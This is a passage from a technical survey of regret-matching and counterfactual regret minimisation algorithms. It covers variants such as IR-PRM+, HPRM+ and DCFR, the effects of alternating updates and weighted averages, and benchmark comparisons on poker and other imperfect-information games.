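x ← max(Q, 0), divided by its sum
play x and observe the payoff vector u
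g ← (u − m) − ((u − m)·x)
R ← max(Q + g, 0)
```

In the example, R + m is (0, 3). Subtracting γ = 0.764 gives (−0.764, 2.236), whose positive part has the required length of 2.236, so the player now chooses the second action with certainty. When the payoffs turn out to be (0, 1), the prediction error is (1, 0), and the totals become (0.236, 2.236). Their length rises to about 2.25. This length can't fall, because the correction g is perpendicular to the positive part of Q. The correction also uses the same strategy x for the predicted and the actual payoffs, so changes in a player's own strategy no longer count as prediction errors.

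Zhang and colleagues interpret the shift as what happens when RM+ receives the prediction in a huge number of tiny portions and updates after each one. Each update is perpendicular to the current vector, so the vector turns without changing length. IR-PRM+ computes the final vector in time proportional to the number of actions.

### The regret bound and its geometric proof

Let zₜ be the strategy proportional to the stored totals Rₜ, and let xₜ be the strategy played after the prediction. With n actions, Zhang and colleagues prove that

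Regret(T) ≤ √(‖R₁‖² + Σₜ ‖gₜ‖²) − (1/2n) Σₜ ‖Rₜ‖ · ‖xₜ − zₜ‖².

The first term is the usual bound for regret matching, with prediction errors in place of regret vectors. The second is subtracted, as in an RVU bound, and grows with the change in strategy between iterations. Its weight can't shrink because ‖Rₜ‖ never decreases.

The credit arises because the stored totals overestimate the player's true regret. If the predicted payoffs arrived in tiny portions, the player would move gradually from zₜ to xₜ while receiving them. In the actual game, the player is already at xₜ, which suits those payoffs better than the strategies along the way. The prediction step adds m − γ to the stored totals, while the true regrets change by m − m·x, so the totals are too high by m·x − γ for every action. In the example, the second action has a predicted payoff of 1, so the overestimate is 1 − 0.764 = 0.236.

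To find how large the overestimate must be, let Q₊ be the positive part of Q. Two vectors a and b of equal length satisfy a·(a − b) = ½‖a − b‖². Applying this to Q₊ and R, and using the fact that the change in true regret is perpendicular to Q₊, gives

overestimate × (sum of the entries of Q₊) = ½‖Q₊ − R‖².

In the example, both sides are about 0.53. The overestimate grows as the prediction turns the vector further. Converting the two vectors into strategies gives the credit in the bound.

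### From the bound to 1/T

Zhang and colleagues use extra-gradient predictions to cancel the two players' terms, and call the result IREG-PRM+. Each player predicts the payoffs against the opponent's stored strategy. The prediction error then depends only on how far the opponent moves from that strategy to the one played, and the opponent's bound has a credit for this movement. As in the argument for CFR, the credits keep the total movement and both regrets bounded, so the gap of the average strategies shrinks like 1/T.

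The best iterate's gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√T for the same reason as with optimistic gradient steps. In some round the strategies barely move, and a small movement implies a small gap. The inference from small movement to small gap fails without the reset to zero, so the version based on RM has the 1/T guarantee for averages but not the 1/√T guarantee for the best iterate.

The method has no step size to tune, and it is scale-invariant if all totals start at zero. But the constants in these results depend on the game. One is the length of the first nonzero regret vector, which sets the initial step and can be very small. Each round also takes more computation than a round of PRM+, because it involves calculating γ and evaluating the payoffs a second time.

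### Removing the second evaluation

Sullins and Kash proved that IR-PRM+ keeps both rates when each player predicts that the last payoffs will repeat. This is harder to prove because the prediction error now depends on the opponent's whole movement between rounds. After round t, the update moves the opponent from the played strategy xₜ to the new stored strategy zₜ₊₁, and the next prediction then moves the opponent from zₜ₊₁ to xₜ₊₁. The regret bound has a negative term that offsets only the second of these moves.

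Their solution is to measure the first part by how much the regret vector grows. Suppose the vector has length 10 and the correction is a perpendicular step of length 1. The vector turns by about 0.1 radians, and its length rises to √101, or about 10.05. A larger turn would have lengthened it more. If ρₜ is the length before round t, then for a player with n actions

‖zₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖² ≤ 2(1 + √n)² · (ρₜ₊₁ − ρₜ)/ρₜ₊₁.

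The total squared movement from these updates is therefore bounded if the lengths stay bounded. It remains to prove that the lengths stay bounded.

Let ρ and σ be the lengths of the row and column players' regret vectors. Sullins and Kash show that, in each round,

growth of ρ ≤ κ/(ρσ) × (column player's credit + latest growth of σ),

and the same holds with the players exchanged. The constant κ depends on the payoff matrix and the numbers of actions. A longer vector for the row player reduces the effect of a given prediction error on its length, and a longer vector for the column player makes that player's strategy move less. If the product ρσ becomes large enough, the factor κ/(ρσ) falls to 1/4 and never rises above it again.

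Let S be the sum of the two lengths after T rounds, and let K be the sum of all credits. Adding up the inequalities gives S ≤ C + K/3 for some constant C. The sum of the players' regrets is at most S − K and can't be negative, so K ≤ S. Then S ≤ C + S/3, so S ≤ 1.5C. The regrets are therefore bounded, and dividing by T gives the 1/T rate.

The proof doesn't give a practical constant. The factor reaches 1/4 when ρσ is

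8(1 + √m)²(1 + √n)²‖A‖²,

where m and n are the numbers of actions. For a 10 × 10 game with ‖A‖ = 10, this is about 240,000. Even if the product never gets that far, the proof limits the sum of regrets only to about 240,000, which guarantees a gap of 0.001 after 240 million rounds. Plain Hedge's 1/√T bound needs 18.4 million. The result establishes how the error scales with T, but it doesn't explain why regret matching is fast in runs of ordinary length. Li and Huang also prove an explicit upper bound on the length of the regret vector for this single-evaluation method.

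### Parameter-free without scale invariance

*A Faster Parameter-Free Regret Matching Algorithm* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Smooth PRM+ instead. The step sizes that give Smooth PRM+ its 1/T rate depend on the minimum it sets for the sum of the totals. With a larger minimum, the same change in the totals has less effect on the strategy, so a larger step is safe. The paper's algorithm, MI-SPRM+, raises the minimum in every round, so the user doesn't have to tune the step size to the game. It has a 1/T guarantee for the average strategies, and Meng and colleagues also observed this rate in experiments.

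This algorithm has no parameters to tune, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it is not scale-invariant, so changing the unit of payoff can change the strategies it produces.

| Method | Guaranteed rate for the average | How it limits swings | Step size to tune | Scale-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM+ and PRM+ | 1/√T | No mechanism | No | Yes |
| Stable PRM+ | T^(−3/4) | Restarts when all totals are small | Yes | No |
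| Smooth PRM+ and ExRM+ | 1/T | Fixed minimum for the sum of totals | Yes | No |
| MI-SPRM+ | 1/T | Rising minimum for the sum of totals | No | No |
| IR-PRM+ (extra-gradient or last-payoff prediction) | 1/T | Length of the regret vector never falls | No | Yes, if totals start at zero |

The guarantees for RM+ and PRM+ in the table are for simultaneous updates. A vector that never gets shorter is sufficient for the fast rate but not necessary. Nguyen and colleagues prove a 1/T rate under alternating updates for a version of PRM+ that halves the prediction and lets the vector get shorter.

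## What do alternating updates and weighted averages change?

Most convergence proofs assume simultaneous updates and equal weights. Since CFR+, practical solvers have usually updated the players in turn, so that the second player responds to the first player's newest strategy. They also give later rounds more weight in the average. With alternation, the players produce different strategies, and the identity between regret and the gap no longer holds. The weights change only the average that the solver computes from those strategies.

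### The extra term under alternation

Suppose the row player updates first. In round t, the row player observes Ayₜ and moves from xₜ to xₜ₊₁. The column player, still holding yₜ, then observes the payoffs against xₜ₊₁ and moves to yₜ₊₁. The row player's regret therefore refers to the pairs (xₜ, yₜ) and the column player's to the pairs (xₜ₊₁, yₜ). Adding the two regrets no longer cancels the payoffs collected, and the identity becomes

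T · gap(x̄⁺, ȳ) = R₁ + R₂ − G, with G = Σₜ (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)ᵀAyₜ.

Here x̄⁺ is the average of x₂, …, x_{T+1}, and G is the row player's total gain from replacing each old strategy with the new one against the same opponent.

If G is negative, the gap can stay large even when both regrets are zero. Suppose the row player wins 1 from the column player when both choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. Both players alternate between actions 0 and 1, starting with 0. The row player earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the same as if it had always played 1. The column player always faces the row player's next action, so it never loses anything. Both regrets are zero after every second round, but both average strategies are (1/2, 1/2), which gives a gap of 1/2. The row player always switches from 1 to 0 while the column player is playing 1, so G falls by 1 every two rounds.

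The original convergence proof for CFR+ omitted this term. Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018) repaired it in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* by showing that G is never negative for CFR or CFR+. Regret matching raises the regret totals of actions that did better than the player's current strategy and lowers the totals of those that did worse. The new strategy therefore does at least as well as the old one against the same payoffs. In a sequential game, this holds at every information set, so the value of the whole strategy can't fall. The old 1/√T bound therefore holds under alternation, and any positive G makes the gap smaller than the regrets alone imply.

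*Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives a formula for this gain. If RM+ resets no total in a round, the gain is ‖r‖² divided by the sum of the new totals, where r is the vector of regrets from that round. For example, a player with totals (2, 1) earns 1/3 against payoffs of (0, 1), so r = (−1/3, 2/3) and the totals become (5/3, 5/3). The new strategy earns 1/2 against the same payoffs, a gain of 1/6, which equals 5/9 divided by 10/3.

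PRM+ lacks this property because it drops its old prediction when it updates. In the earlier example, with totals (1, 2) and a last regret vector of (0, 2), PRM+ plays (0.2, 0.8). If the next payoffs are (0, 0.1), the player earns 0.08. The updated strategy is about (0.29, 0.71), which would earn only 0.071 against the same payoffs. The repair for CFR+ therefore doesn't apply to PCFR+.

### Alternating regret

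Under alternation, each yₜ meets two row strategies, xₜ before the row player's update and xₜ₊₁ after it. Alternating regret counts both:

AltRegret(T) = max over p of Σₜ (2p − xₜ − xₜ₊₁)ᵀAyₜ.

The column player's version compares yₜ and yₜ₊₁ against xₜ₊₁ in the same way. When the two are added, each payoff cancels against the next, leaving only the first and last:

2T · gap(x̄⁺, ȳ) = AltRegret₁ + AltRegret₂ + x₁ᵀAy₁ − x_{T+1}ᵀAy_{T+1}.

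In the example with actions 0 and 1, both alternating regrets grow by 1/2 per round, which correctly gives a gap of 1/2.

*Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this quantity as ordinary regret plus "cheating regret", which evaluates the learner's next strategy on payoffs already used to choose it. Alternating regret can therefore grow more slowly than √T even against an adversary.

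In the regret proof for Hedge, the logarithm of the total weight grows each round by η times the average payoff along a path from xₜ to xₜ₊₁. Ordinary regret uses the payoff at the start of the path instead of that average, which gives an error of order η per round. Alternating regret uses the mean of the payoffs at the two ends, as the trapezoid rule does for an integral, and its error is only of order η². The bound on alternating regret becomes 2(ln n)/η plus a term of order η²T. With the best step size, this is of order T^(1/3) (ln n)^(2/3), so the gap shrinks like T^(−2/3). Hait and colleagues also prove that Hedge with a fixed step can't improve on the exponent 1/3.

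Modified versions of Hedge can reduce the alternating regret to order ln n, whatever the opponent does. Tao and Zheng (2026) achieved this in *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* and proved that no algorithm can do better. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026) reaches the same order with a corrected form of Hedge. When two such learners play each other, their gap is of order (ln n)/T, and the proof doesn't need to show that either player is predictable.

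PRM+ has no such guarantee. Hait and colleagues prove that an adversary can force its alternating regret to grow at least as fast as √T. As with ordinary regret, this worst case doesn't determine how fast self-play converges. They conclude that an explanation of PRM+'s speed has to use the structure of the game.

### Gradient steps in turn

The game f(x, y) = xy shows what alternation does to gradient steps. The updates are

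xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ηyₜ, yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ηxₜ₊₁.

Substitution shows that x² + y² + ηxy stays constant. For η below 2, the strategies move around an ellipse, whereas simultaneous updates make them spiral outward. The first update implies that y₁ + … + y_T = (x_{T+1} − x₁)/η, which stays bounded, so the average of the y's shrinks like 1/T.

Probabilities can't go below zero, and the projections that enforce this limit interrupt the motion of the strategies. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Nan and colleagues proved in 2026 that projected alternating gradient steps still achieve a 1/T rate for the average strategies in every finite matrix game.

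### Half prediction

For regret matching, Nguyen and colleagues adapted the RVU bound to alternating regret:

AltRegret(T) ≤ α + β Σₜ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖² − γ Σₜ ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖².

The constants may depend on the payoff sequence but not on T. If each player's β is small enough compared with the other's γ, the movement terms cancel as they do for optimistic Hedge. The gap is then at most (α₁ + α₂ + the range of the payoffs)/(2T).

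Their method, half-prediction RM+ (HPRM+), keeps the totals of PRM+ but adds only half of the last regret vector when choosing a strategy. With totals (1, 2) and a last regret vector of (0, 2), it plays in proportion to (1, 3) instead of PRM+'s (1, 4). If the next payoffs are (0, 1), the totals become (0.25, 2.25). The length of the vector of totals rises from 2.236 to 2.264, whereas under PRM+ it falls to 2.209.

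The length can still fall under HPRM+ in other rounds. The proof therefore tracks a corrected quantity,

‖Rₜ‖² − λ‖Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁‖²,

where λ is the fraction of the last regret vector that the method adds. RM+ has λ = 0 and PRM+ has λ = 1. In each round this quantity changes by at least (1 − 2λ)‖Rₜ₊₁ − Rₜ‖², so it never falls if λ is at most 1/2. But the factor 1 − 2λ also appears in the upper bound on the length of R, where a positive value adds a term that the proof can't cancel. At λ = 1/2 the factor is zero, and both parts of the proof work.

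No other fixed multiplier satisfies the alternating RVU bound on every bounded payoff sequence. Nguyen and colleagues prove this with two constructions:

- For λ above 1/2, they build payoffs that shrink by a constant factor from one block of rounds to the next. The totals shrink by the same factor, so the strategies repeat forever. Alternating regret stays bounded while the movement credit grows in proportion to T, which violates the bound.
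- For λ below 1/2, they build payoffs whose squared changes add up to only about log T, while alternating regret grows like √T. The construction needs more actions as λ approaches 1/2. Four are enough for RM+, and λ = 1/3 takes 26.

HPRM+ therefore has a 1/T guarantee for the average in every finite matrix game. The squared gaps of the strategy pairs played add up to at most a constant C², so the best of T pairs has a gap of at most C/√T. The gap of the last iterate goes to zero, and the strategies converge to a single equilibrium even if the game has many. Alternating IR-PRM+ has the same guarantees, but it must solve for a shift in every round.

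Failing the condition doesn't prove that a multiplier is slow in self-play, so Nguyen and colleagues looked for slow cases numerically. They found one game each for λ = 0.0001, 0.01 and 1/3 in which the average's gap shrank roughly like 1/√T and the last iterate was still oscillating after a billion iterations. HPRM+ showed a 1/T rate in all three. The game for λ = 1/3 has 177,702 actions per player, so it is weak evidence about ordinary benchmarks. They found no comparable game for any λ above 1/2.

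Alternating PRM+ is in that range, and there is still no general proof that its average, best or last iterate converges, even in matrix games. Its CFR version is among the fastest solvers in practice. Nguyen and colleagues ran alternating PRM+ for a million iterations on one 3 × 3 game, and the gap of its average iterate shrank at about 1/T even while both regret vectors were getting shorter.

### A game in which the order of updates decides convergence

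Nguyen and colleagues also prove that HPRM+ can need alternation for its strategies to converge at all. Their game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that is always worse than the others:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Fourth** | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, players who start from the even mixture are already at equilibrium. Here the fourth action moves them away from it. Against the even mixture of all four, the actions earn 1, 0.75, 0.75 and −2.5, so after one simultaneous update both players use (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) and never play the fourth action again.

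Because the game treats both players alike, learners that update simultaneously always hold identical strategies. Those strategies keep circling, and their gap never settles below 1/√3 (about 0.58). With alternating updates from the same start, the strategies converge to the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Under simultaneous updates, only the last iterate fails to converge. The average still converges because HPRM+ has √T regret against any opponent.

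### Is alternation optimism in disguise?

A common explanation for why alternation helps is that the second player has seen the first player's new strategy, and so in effect has a perfect prediction. Li and Huang tested this by comparing two methods that give the column player the same information. In both, the column player computes a regret vector against the row player's new strategy. Alternating RM+ adds this vector to the totals permanently. The matched predictive method uses it only to choose the next strategy, and adds regrets against the row player's previous strategy to its totals instead.

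They ran both methods on 60 games with the payoff matrix

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

for values of a between 1.05 and 4. The predictive method's gap was 5 to 154 times larger, with a median of about 29. Its column player's totals never exceeded 0.0085, so the temporary prediction dominated the choice of strategy and made it jump between pure actions. Under alternation the totals grew to between 37 and 60, and each new regret vector could shift the strategy only slightly.

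The accompanying theorem assumes that the alternating column player's strategy stays away from pure actions. Under that assumption, either the predictive method keeps returning to pure actions, and the two runs are a fixed distance apart infinitely often, or it eventually stops returning to them. The runs are consistent with the assumption and the first outcome, but Li and Huang have proved neither.

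On 47 other matrix games, the median gap after 20,000 iterations was 33 times larger for the matched predictive method than for alternating RM+, and 41 times larger for simultaneous RM+. Ordinary PRM+, in which both players predict, had a gap 7.7 times smaller than that of alternating RM+. Prediction can therefore reduce the gap more than alternation does, but it did so less consistently. PRM+ did worse than alternating RM+ on matrices whose largest singular value was at least 10⁷ times the smallest, whereas alternation beat simultaneous updates by a median factor of at least 13.5 at every ratio tested. Combining prediction with alternation typically made the gap about three times smaller than the better of the two did alone.

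Li and Huang also varied how much of the new information the column player added to its totals. Adding half of it permanently brought the median gap within a factor of 1.7 of the gap under full alternation. But replacing 1% of the new information with information from the previous round made the gap 2.6 times larger.

The weighted form of the identity with G splits the speed-up of alternating over simultaneous updates into two parts. In the median game, smaller regrets accounted for 60% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and the gain term G accounted for most of the rest.

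These results rule out the literal version of the explanation, but not every form of prediction. The size of the difference depends on the game. The matched predictive method was 75 times worse than alternating RM+ in Kuhn poker and about 1,500 times worse in Leduc, but the two were within 10% of each other in two large versions of liar's dice. Alternation doesn't help every algorithm, since alternating fictitious play still has regret of order √T in matching pennies from almost every starting point.

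### Weighted averages

Give round t a weight wₜ ≥ 0, and let W be the sum of the weights. The proof of the original identity works unchanged if every payoff in round t is multiplied by wₜ. With simultaneous updates,

W · gap(Σₜ wₜxₜ/W, Σₜ wₜyₜ/W) = R₁ʷ + R₂ʷ,

where R₁ʷ and R₂ʷ are the weighted regrets. With alternating updates, wₜ applies to xₜ₊₁ and yₜ, and the right-hand side also includes −Σₜ wₜ(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)ᵀAyₜ.

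CFR+ uses linear weights, wₜ = t, so a bad first strategy makes up only 2/(T(T + 1)) of the average instead of 1/T. But low ordinary regret doesn't guarantee low weighted regret. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, linear averaging is sound for CFR+, but the proof doesn't cover plain CFR.

The resets in RM+ account for the difference. Using weights of 1, 2, …, T is the same as adding up the regrets over T stretches of play (rounds 1 to T, rounds 2 to T, and so on). Under RM+, an action's total is never negative at the start of a stretch, so its final total is at least its regret over that stretch. The weighted regret is therefore at most T times the largest final total, or 2T√(nT). Dividing by W gives about 4√(n/T), twice the bound for equal weights. Burch and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for CFR+ with alternating updates.

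Plain regret matching can fail this test. Suppose the first of two actions has payoff 1 and the second has payoff 0 for the first half of the run, and then the payoffs swap. The second action's total regret falls to about −T/2 and takes the whole second half to recover, so the learner never switches. Its ordinary regret at the end is close to zero, but its linearly weighted average regret is about 1/2. RM+ plays the second action with probability 2/3 one round after the swap.

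Heavier weights on late rounds, such as the quadratic weights wₜ = t², strengthen this effect. *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, by Naifeng Zhang, Stephen McAleer and Tuomas Sandholm (2026), lets the weighting change during the run. In the HS30 version that Nguyen and colleagues use, the solver multiplies the accumulated average by ((k − 1)/k)^(30 − 5k/T) at iteration k before adding the new strategy. The exponent depends on T, so the user has to choose T in advance.

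| Weights | Share of weight on the last tenth of the run | RM+'s bound compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 1 |
| Linear | 19% | 2 times larger |
| Quadratic | 27% | 3 times larger |
| HS30 | 94% | 26 times larger |

The guarantee gets worse as the weights become more uneven, so it can't explain why uneven weights often do better in practice. They do better when late strategies are much closer to equilibrium than early ones. If the strategies keep circling at the same distance from equilibrium, as in the game xy with alternating gradient steps, linear weights leave an error of order 1/T, and putting even more weight on late strategies increases it.

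### Discounting regrets as well

Discounted CFR (DCFR), which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, also reduces the influence of old regrets. After iteration t, it multiplies

- positive regret totals by t^α/(t^α + 1),
- negative regret totals by t^β/(t^β + 1), and
- the accumulated average strategy by (t/(t + 1))^γ.

The standard setting is α = 3/2, β = 0 and γ = 2. Setting γ = 2 gives the average quadratic weights. Setting β = 0 halves negative totals in every iteration, so a total of −8 shrinks to about −0.008 after ten iterations if no new regret is added. Plain CFR would keep it at −8, and CFR+ would reset it to zero immediately. The discount on positive totals is strong only in early iterations. A positive regret from the first iteration eventually shrinks to about 11% of its original size, but one from the hundredth keeps about 82%.

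Linear weights, quadratic weights, γ and HS30 affect only the average. A solver can therefore keep several differently weighted averages from one run and return the one with the smallest gap. In contrast, α and β change the regret totals, and so change the strategies that both players use from then on. The schedules of Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm also change play when they vary α and β.

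## How fast do these solvers converge when measured on benchmark games?

Variants of CFR usually converge much faster than their 1/√T guarantee, and on large poker games they have beaten methods with a 1/T guarantee. No variant is fastest on every game. In the newest comparisons, predictive variants are fastest on many small and medium-sized games, while variants that discount old regrets are fastest on endgames of no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

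### Reading the measurements

A measured slope describes one algorithm on one game over a limited range of iterations. Li and Huang timed Kim and Sandholm's GPU version of CFR+ on six games and recorded when exploitability first passed each of three targets. The highest target was about 6.7 times the lowest. An error that shrinks like 1/T takes about 6.7 times as long to reach the lowest target as the highest, and one that shrinks like 1/√T takes about 44 times as long.

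The actual ratio was 3.3 in an endgame covering the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, 8.2 in an endgame that starts one round earlier, and 22.7 in a small version of Battleship. On a log-log plot, these ratios correspond to slopes of about −1.6, −0.9 and −0.6, although the algorithm and its guarantee were the same in all three games.

The results also depend on which strategies the researchers evaluate. Nguyen and colleagues count a target as reached when either the last iterate or the HS30 average reaches it. The HS30 average gives most of its weight to late rounds. The last iterate and the HS30 average usually had much lower exploitability than the equally weighted average, the one the 1/T theorems cover. Zhang and colleagues plot the smallest gap found so far, so their curves never rise, even if the last iterate oscillates.

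Game names can be misleading because researchers use different versions of the same game and count its size differently. Nguyen and colleagues count 936 information sets in Leduc hold'em, while Li and Huang count 4,620 because they give each player an information set at every position, including those where the other player acts or the hand is over. Payoff units also differ. An exploitability of 10 is impossible in Kuhn poker, where a player can lose at most 2 chips, but it is a fairly small error in an endgame played with stacks of 20,000.

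Some solvers also get more tuning than others. Optimistic methods usually need a step size for each game, and DCFR has three exponents chosen by experiment, while CFR+ and PCFR+ have no parameters apart from the weights in the average.

Small measured differences between solvers are weak evidence that one is better. Nguyen and colleagues ran each solver once per game and warn against relying on differences of a few percent in running time. Identical runs on a graphics processor can also give different results, because the processor may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Li and Huang repeated one hold'em endgame 20 times, and the final exploitability in four runs differed by about 0.6% from that in the others.

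### Limit hold'em and the early 1/T methods

The largest test of CFR+ described here is the 2015 solution of heads-up limit hold'em by Michael Bowling and colleagues. It ran for 1,579 iterations of just over an hour each and used about 37 machine-years. Kim and Sandholm explain that one part of the program handled the first two betting rounds, sent probabilities to the machines responsible for later play, and waited for them to return values. The final exploitability was 0.986 mbb/g. This single measurement doesn't show how fast CFR+ converged, and no other algorithm ran on the full game for comparison.

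In 2018, Christian Kroer and colleagues applied the excessive gap technique to large sequential games, using a GPU program that exploited the structure of poker. Farina and colleagues cite that study and others in their work on stable-predictive CFR as evidence that methods with a 1/T guarantee performed worse than CFR+.

Optimistic methods had mixed results in 2019. In their work on dilated regularizers, Farina and colleagues compared optimistic OMD and optimistic FTRL with CFR and CFR+ on three games. In Kuhn poker and the matrix game with rows (5, −1) and (0, 1), the last iterates of the optimistic methods had gaps up to 12 orders of magnitude smaller than those of CFR and CFR+. The matrix game was unusually hard for CFR+. Over the first 20,000 iterations, the gap of its linearly weighted average shrank like T^(−0.74), slower than 1/T but faster than its guaranteed rate.

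The third game was a version of Leduc with ten cards and 390 decision points per player. In this game, CFR+ had a smaller gap than optimistic FTRL, which in turn had a smaller gap than optimistic OMD. The researchers set the step size of the optimistic methods separately for each game, at 0.1 in the matrix game, 2 in Kuhn and 200 in Leduc, so the Leduc result isn't simply due to the very small steps that theory prescribes.

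Optimistic FTRL had a smaller sum of regrets than CFR+ in all three games, yet CFR+ had a smaller gap in Leduc. Farina and colleagues could not explain this result. The sum of regrets determines the gap exactly only for equally weighted averages under simultaneous updates, so weighted averaging, alternating updates or both could account for CFR+'s smaller gap.

### Discounting overtakes CFR+

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, reported that DCFR outperformed CFR+ in every game they tested. They used quadratic instead of linear weights in CFR+'s average because they had found that CFR+ converged faster that way. Their tests included four no-limit hold'em endgames from Libratus, the program that beat top professionals in 2017, and they selected these endgames before running the tests.

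The best exponents for DCFR varied from game to game, but Brown and Sandholm settled on one setting that was consistently stronger than CFR+. This makes their comparison more useful than one that tunes the solver separately for each game. Linear CFR, which gives iteration t a weight of t in both the regrets and the average strategy, performed well. Adding CFR+'s reset of negative regrets to linear CFR gave worse results than either method alone, although the combination has the same theoretical bound as linear CFR.

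In a simple example, a player chooses among three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. All the solvers start by playing each action with equal probability, so the expected payoff in the first iteration is about −333,333. The first two actions each end that iteration with a regret total of about 333,333, and each later iteration changes those totals by less than 1. CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action, whereas linear CFR needs only 970 because the first iteration soon loses its influence.

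Farina and colleagues tested stable-predictive CFR, which has a T^(−3/4) guarantee, on four Libratus endgames, two covering the last two betting rounds and two covering only the last. DCFR did better in all four, though its guarantee is only 1/√T. With simultaneous updates and the step size from the theory, the stable-predictive method beat plain CFR in both smaller endgames, almost immediately in one and after about 800 iterations in the other.

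In the larger endgames, where those steps were too small, the researchers tried three settings that allowed larger steps and kept the best. With simultaneous updates, the method then beat plain CFR but still did not beat DCFR. It compared less favorably with both when updates alternated.

### Prediction is strong outside poker

In the paper that introduced PCFR+, Farina and colleagues compared it with CFR+, DCFR and linear CFR on 18 games, using alternating updates and quadratic averaging. PCFR+ converged faster than the others in all but two games, both of them poker, and sometimes by two or more orders of magnitude. DCFR was fastest on poker except in shallow versions of the game. Earlier papers had relied heavily on poker, and the researchers noted that the ranking of the older algorithms was also reversed in other kinds of games.

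Li and Huang later compared four solvers on 12 games, running each for 1,000 iterations with the same program. The table gives the exploitability they measured with alternating updates in six of the games. Goofspiel is a card game in which players bid for prizes, and in liar's dice they make claims about hidden dice.

| Game | CFR | CFR+ | DCFR | PCFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | **2.2 × 10⁻⁸** |
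| Battleship | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | **2.2 × 10⁻⁷** |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2.1 × 10⁻² | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | **3.7 × 10⁻⁴** |
| Liar's dice, one five-sided die each | 5.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | **1.7 × 10⁻⁵** | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No-limit hold'em, last round | 5.4 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | **8.5 × 10⁻⁵** | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No-limit hold'em, last two rounds | 5.3 × 10⁻² | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ | **2.7 × 10⁻⁴** | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

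PCFR+ and DCFR each had the lowest exploitability in six of the 12 games. PCFR+'s lead was a factor of more than 3,000 in Battleship but narrow in six-card Goofspiel. DCFR led in Leduc and in both hold'em endgames, where its exploitability was roughly four to six times lower than that of PCFR+.

Switching from simultaneous to alternating updates can reverse the solvers' ranking. With simultaneous updates, PCFR+ performed best in 11 of the 12 games. In the two-round hold'em endgame, its exploitability was 0.0015, compared with 0.018 for DCFR. Alternating updates reduced DCFR's exploitability by a factor of 65 and PCFR+'s by only 1.5, which put DCFR ahead.

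Across all solvers and games, alternating updates gave lower exploitability than simultaneous updates in 44 of 48 comparisons. They still did so in 41 when Li and Huang counted each alternating iteration as two simultaneous ones. The four exceptions in the first count all came from Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, where both methods had already come within about a millionth of equilibrium.

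### Most newer methods appear to converge linearly

Zhang and colleagues tested PCFR+, DCFR, their own IR-PCFR+ and an optimistic gradient method with an adaptive step size. They ran the solvers on the 3 × 3 counterexample to fast convergence of PRM+ and on small versions of Kuhn, Leduc, liar's dice, Goofspiel and Battleship. They tried each solver with simultaneous updates, alternating updates and extra-gradient steps, except DCFR, which they ran only with the first two because it normally makes no predictions.

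No method was consistently best. The last iterates of most methods, except DCFR, PCFR+ and extra-gradient PCFR+, appeared to converge at a linear rate, which is eventually faster than both 1/√T and 1/T. Most of the other methods therefore overtook DCFR at high accuracy, and DCFR kept only a slight lead in the average iterate on Leduc. A method that leads after 1,000 iterations may fall behind later.

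Alternation still helped, but it mattered less for the two newer methods. The last iterates of their simultaneous versions also appeared to converge, about as fast as those of the alternating versions and occasionally faster. The adaptive gradient method performed about as well as IR-PCFR+, although it is not a form of regret matching. Both take more computation per iteration than PCFR+ or DCFR, which the plots don't show because their horizontal axis counts payoff evaluations.

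### Six solvers on fifteen games

The widest recent comparison is by Nguyen and colleagues. Their games range from Kuhn poker, with 12 information sets, to a no-limit hold'em endgame with about 6.7 million information sets and 35 billion positions. They ran between 200 and 100,000 iterations, depending on the game, and used alternating updates throughout. Each solver ran on one processor thread and had the same choice of averages.

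The experiments recorded when each solver reached exploitability targets of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. At least three solvers reached the target in 33 of the 45 combinations of game and target. The table shows how often each solver finished first or in the top three, including ties.

| Solver | Main difference from CFR+ | First, by iterations | Top three, by iterations | First, by time | Top three, by time |
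|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCFR+ | Half of the prediction | 10 | 28 | 14 | 30 |
| SAPCFR+ | One third of the prediction | 10 | 22 | 10 | 24 |
| PCFR+ | Full prediction | 3 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| PDCFR+ | Prediction and discounted regrets | 6 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| IR-PCFR+ | Prediction that keeps the regret vector's length | 2 | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| DCFR+ | Discounted regrets | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

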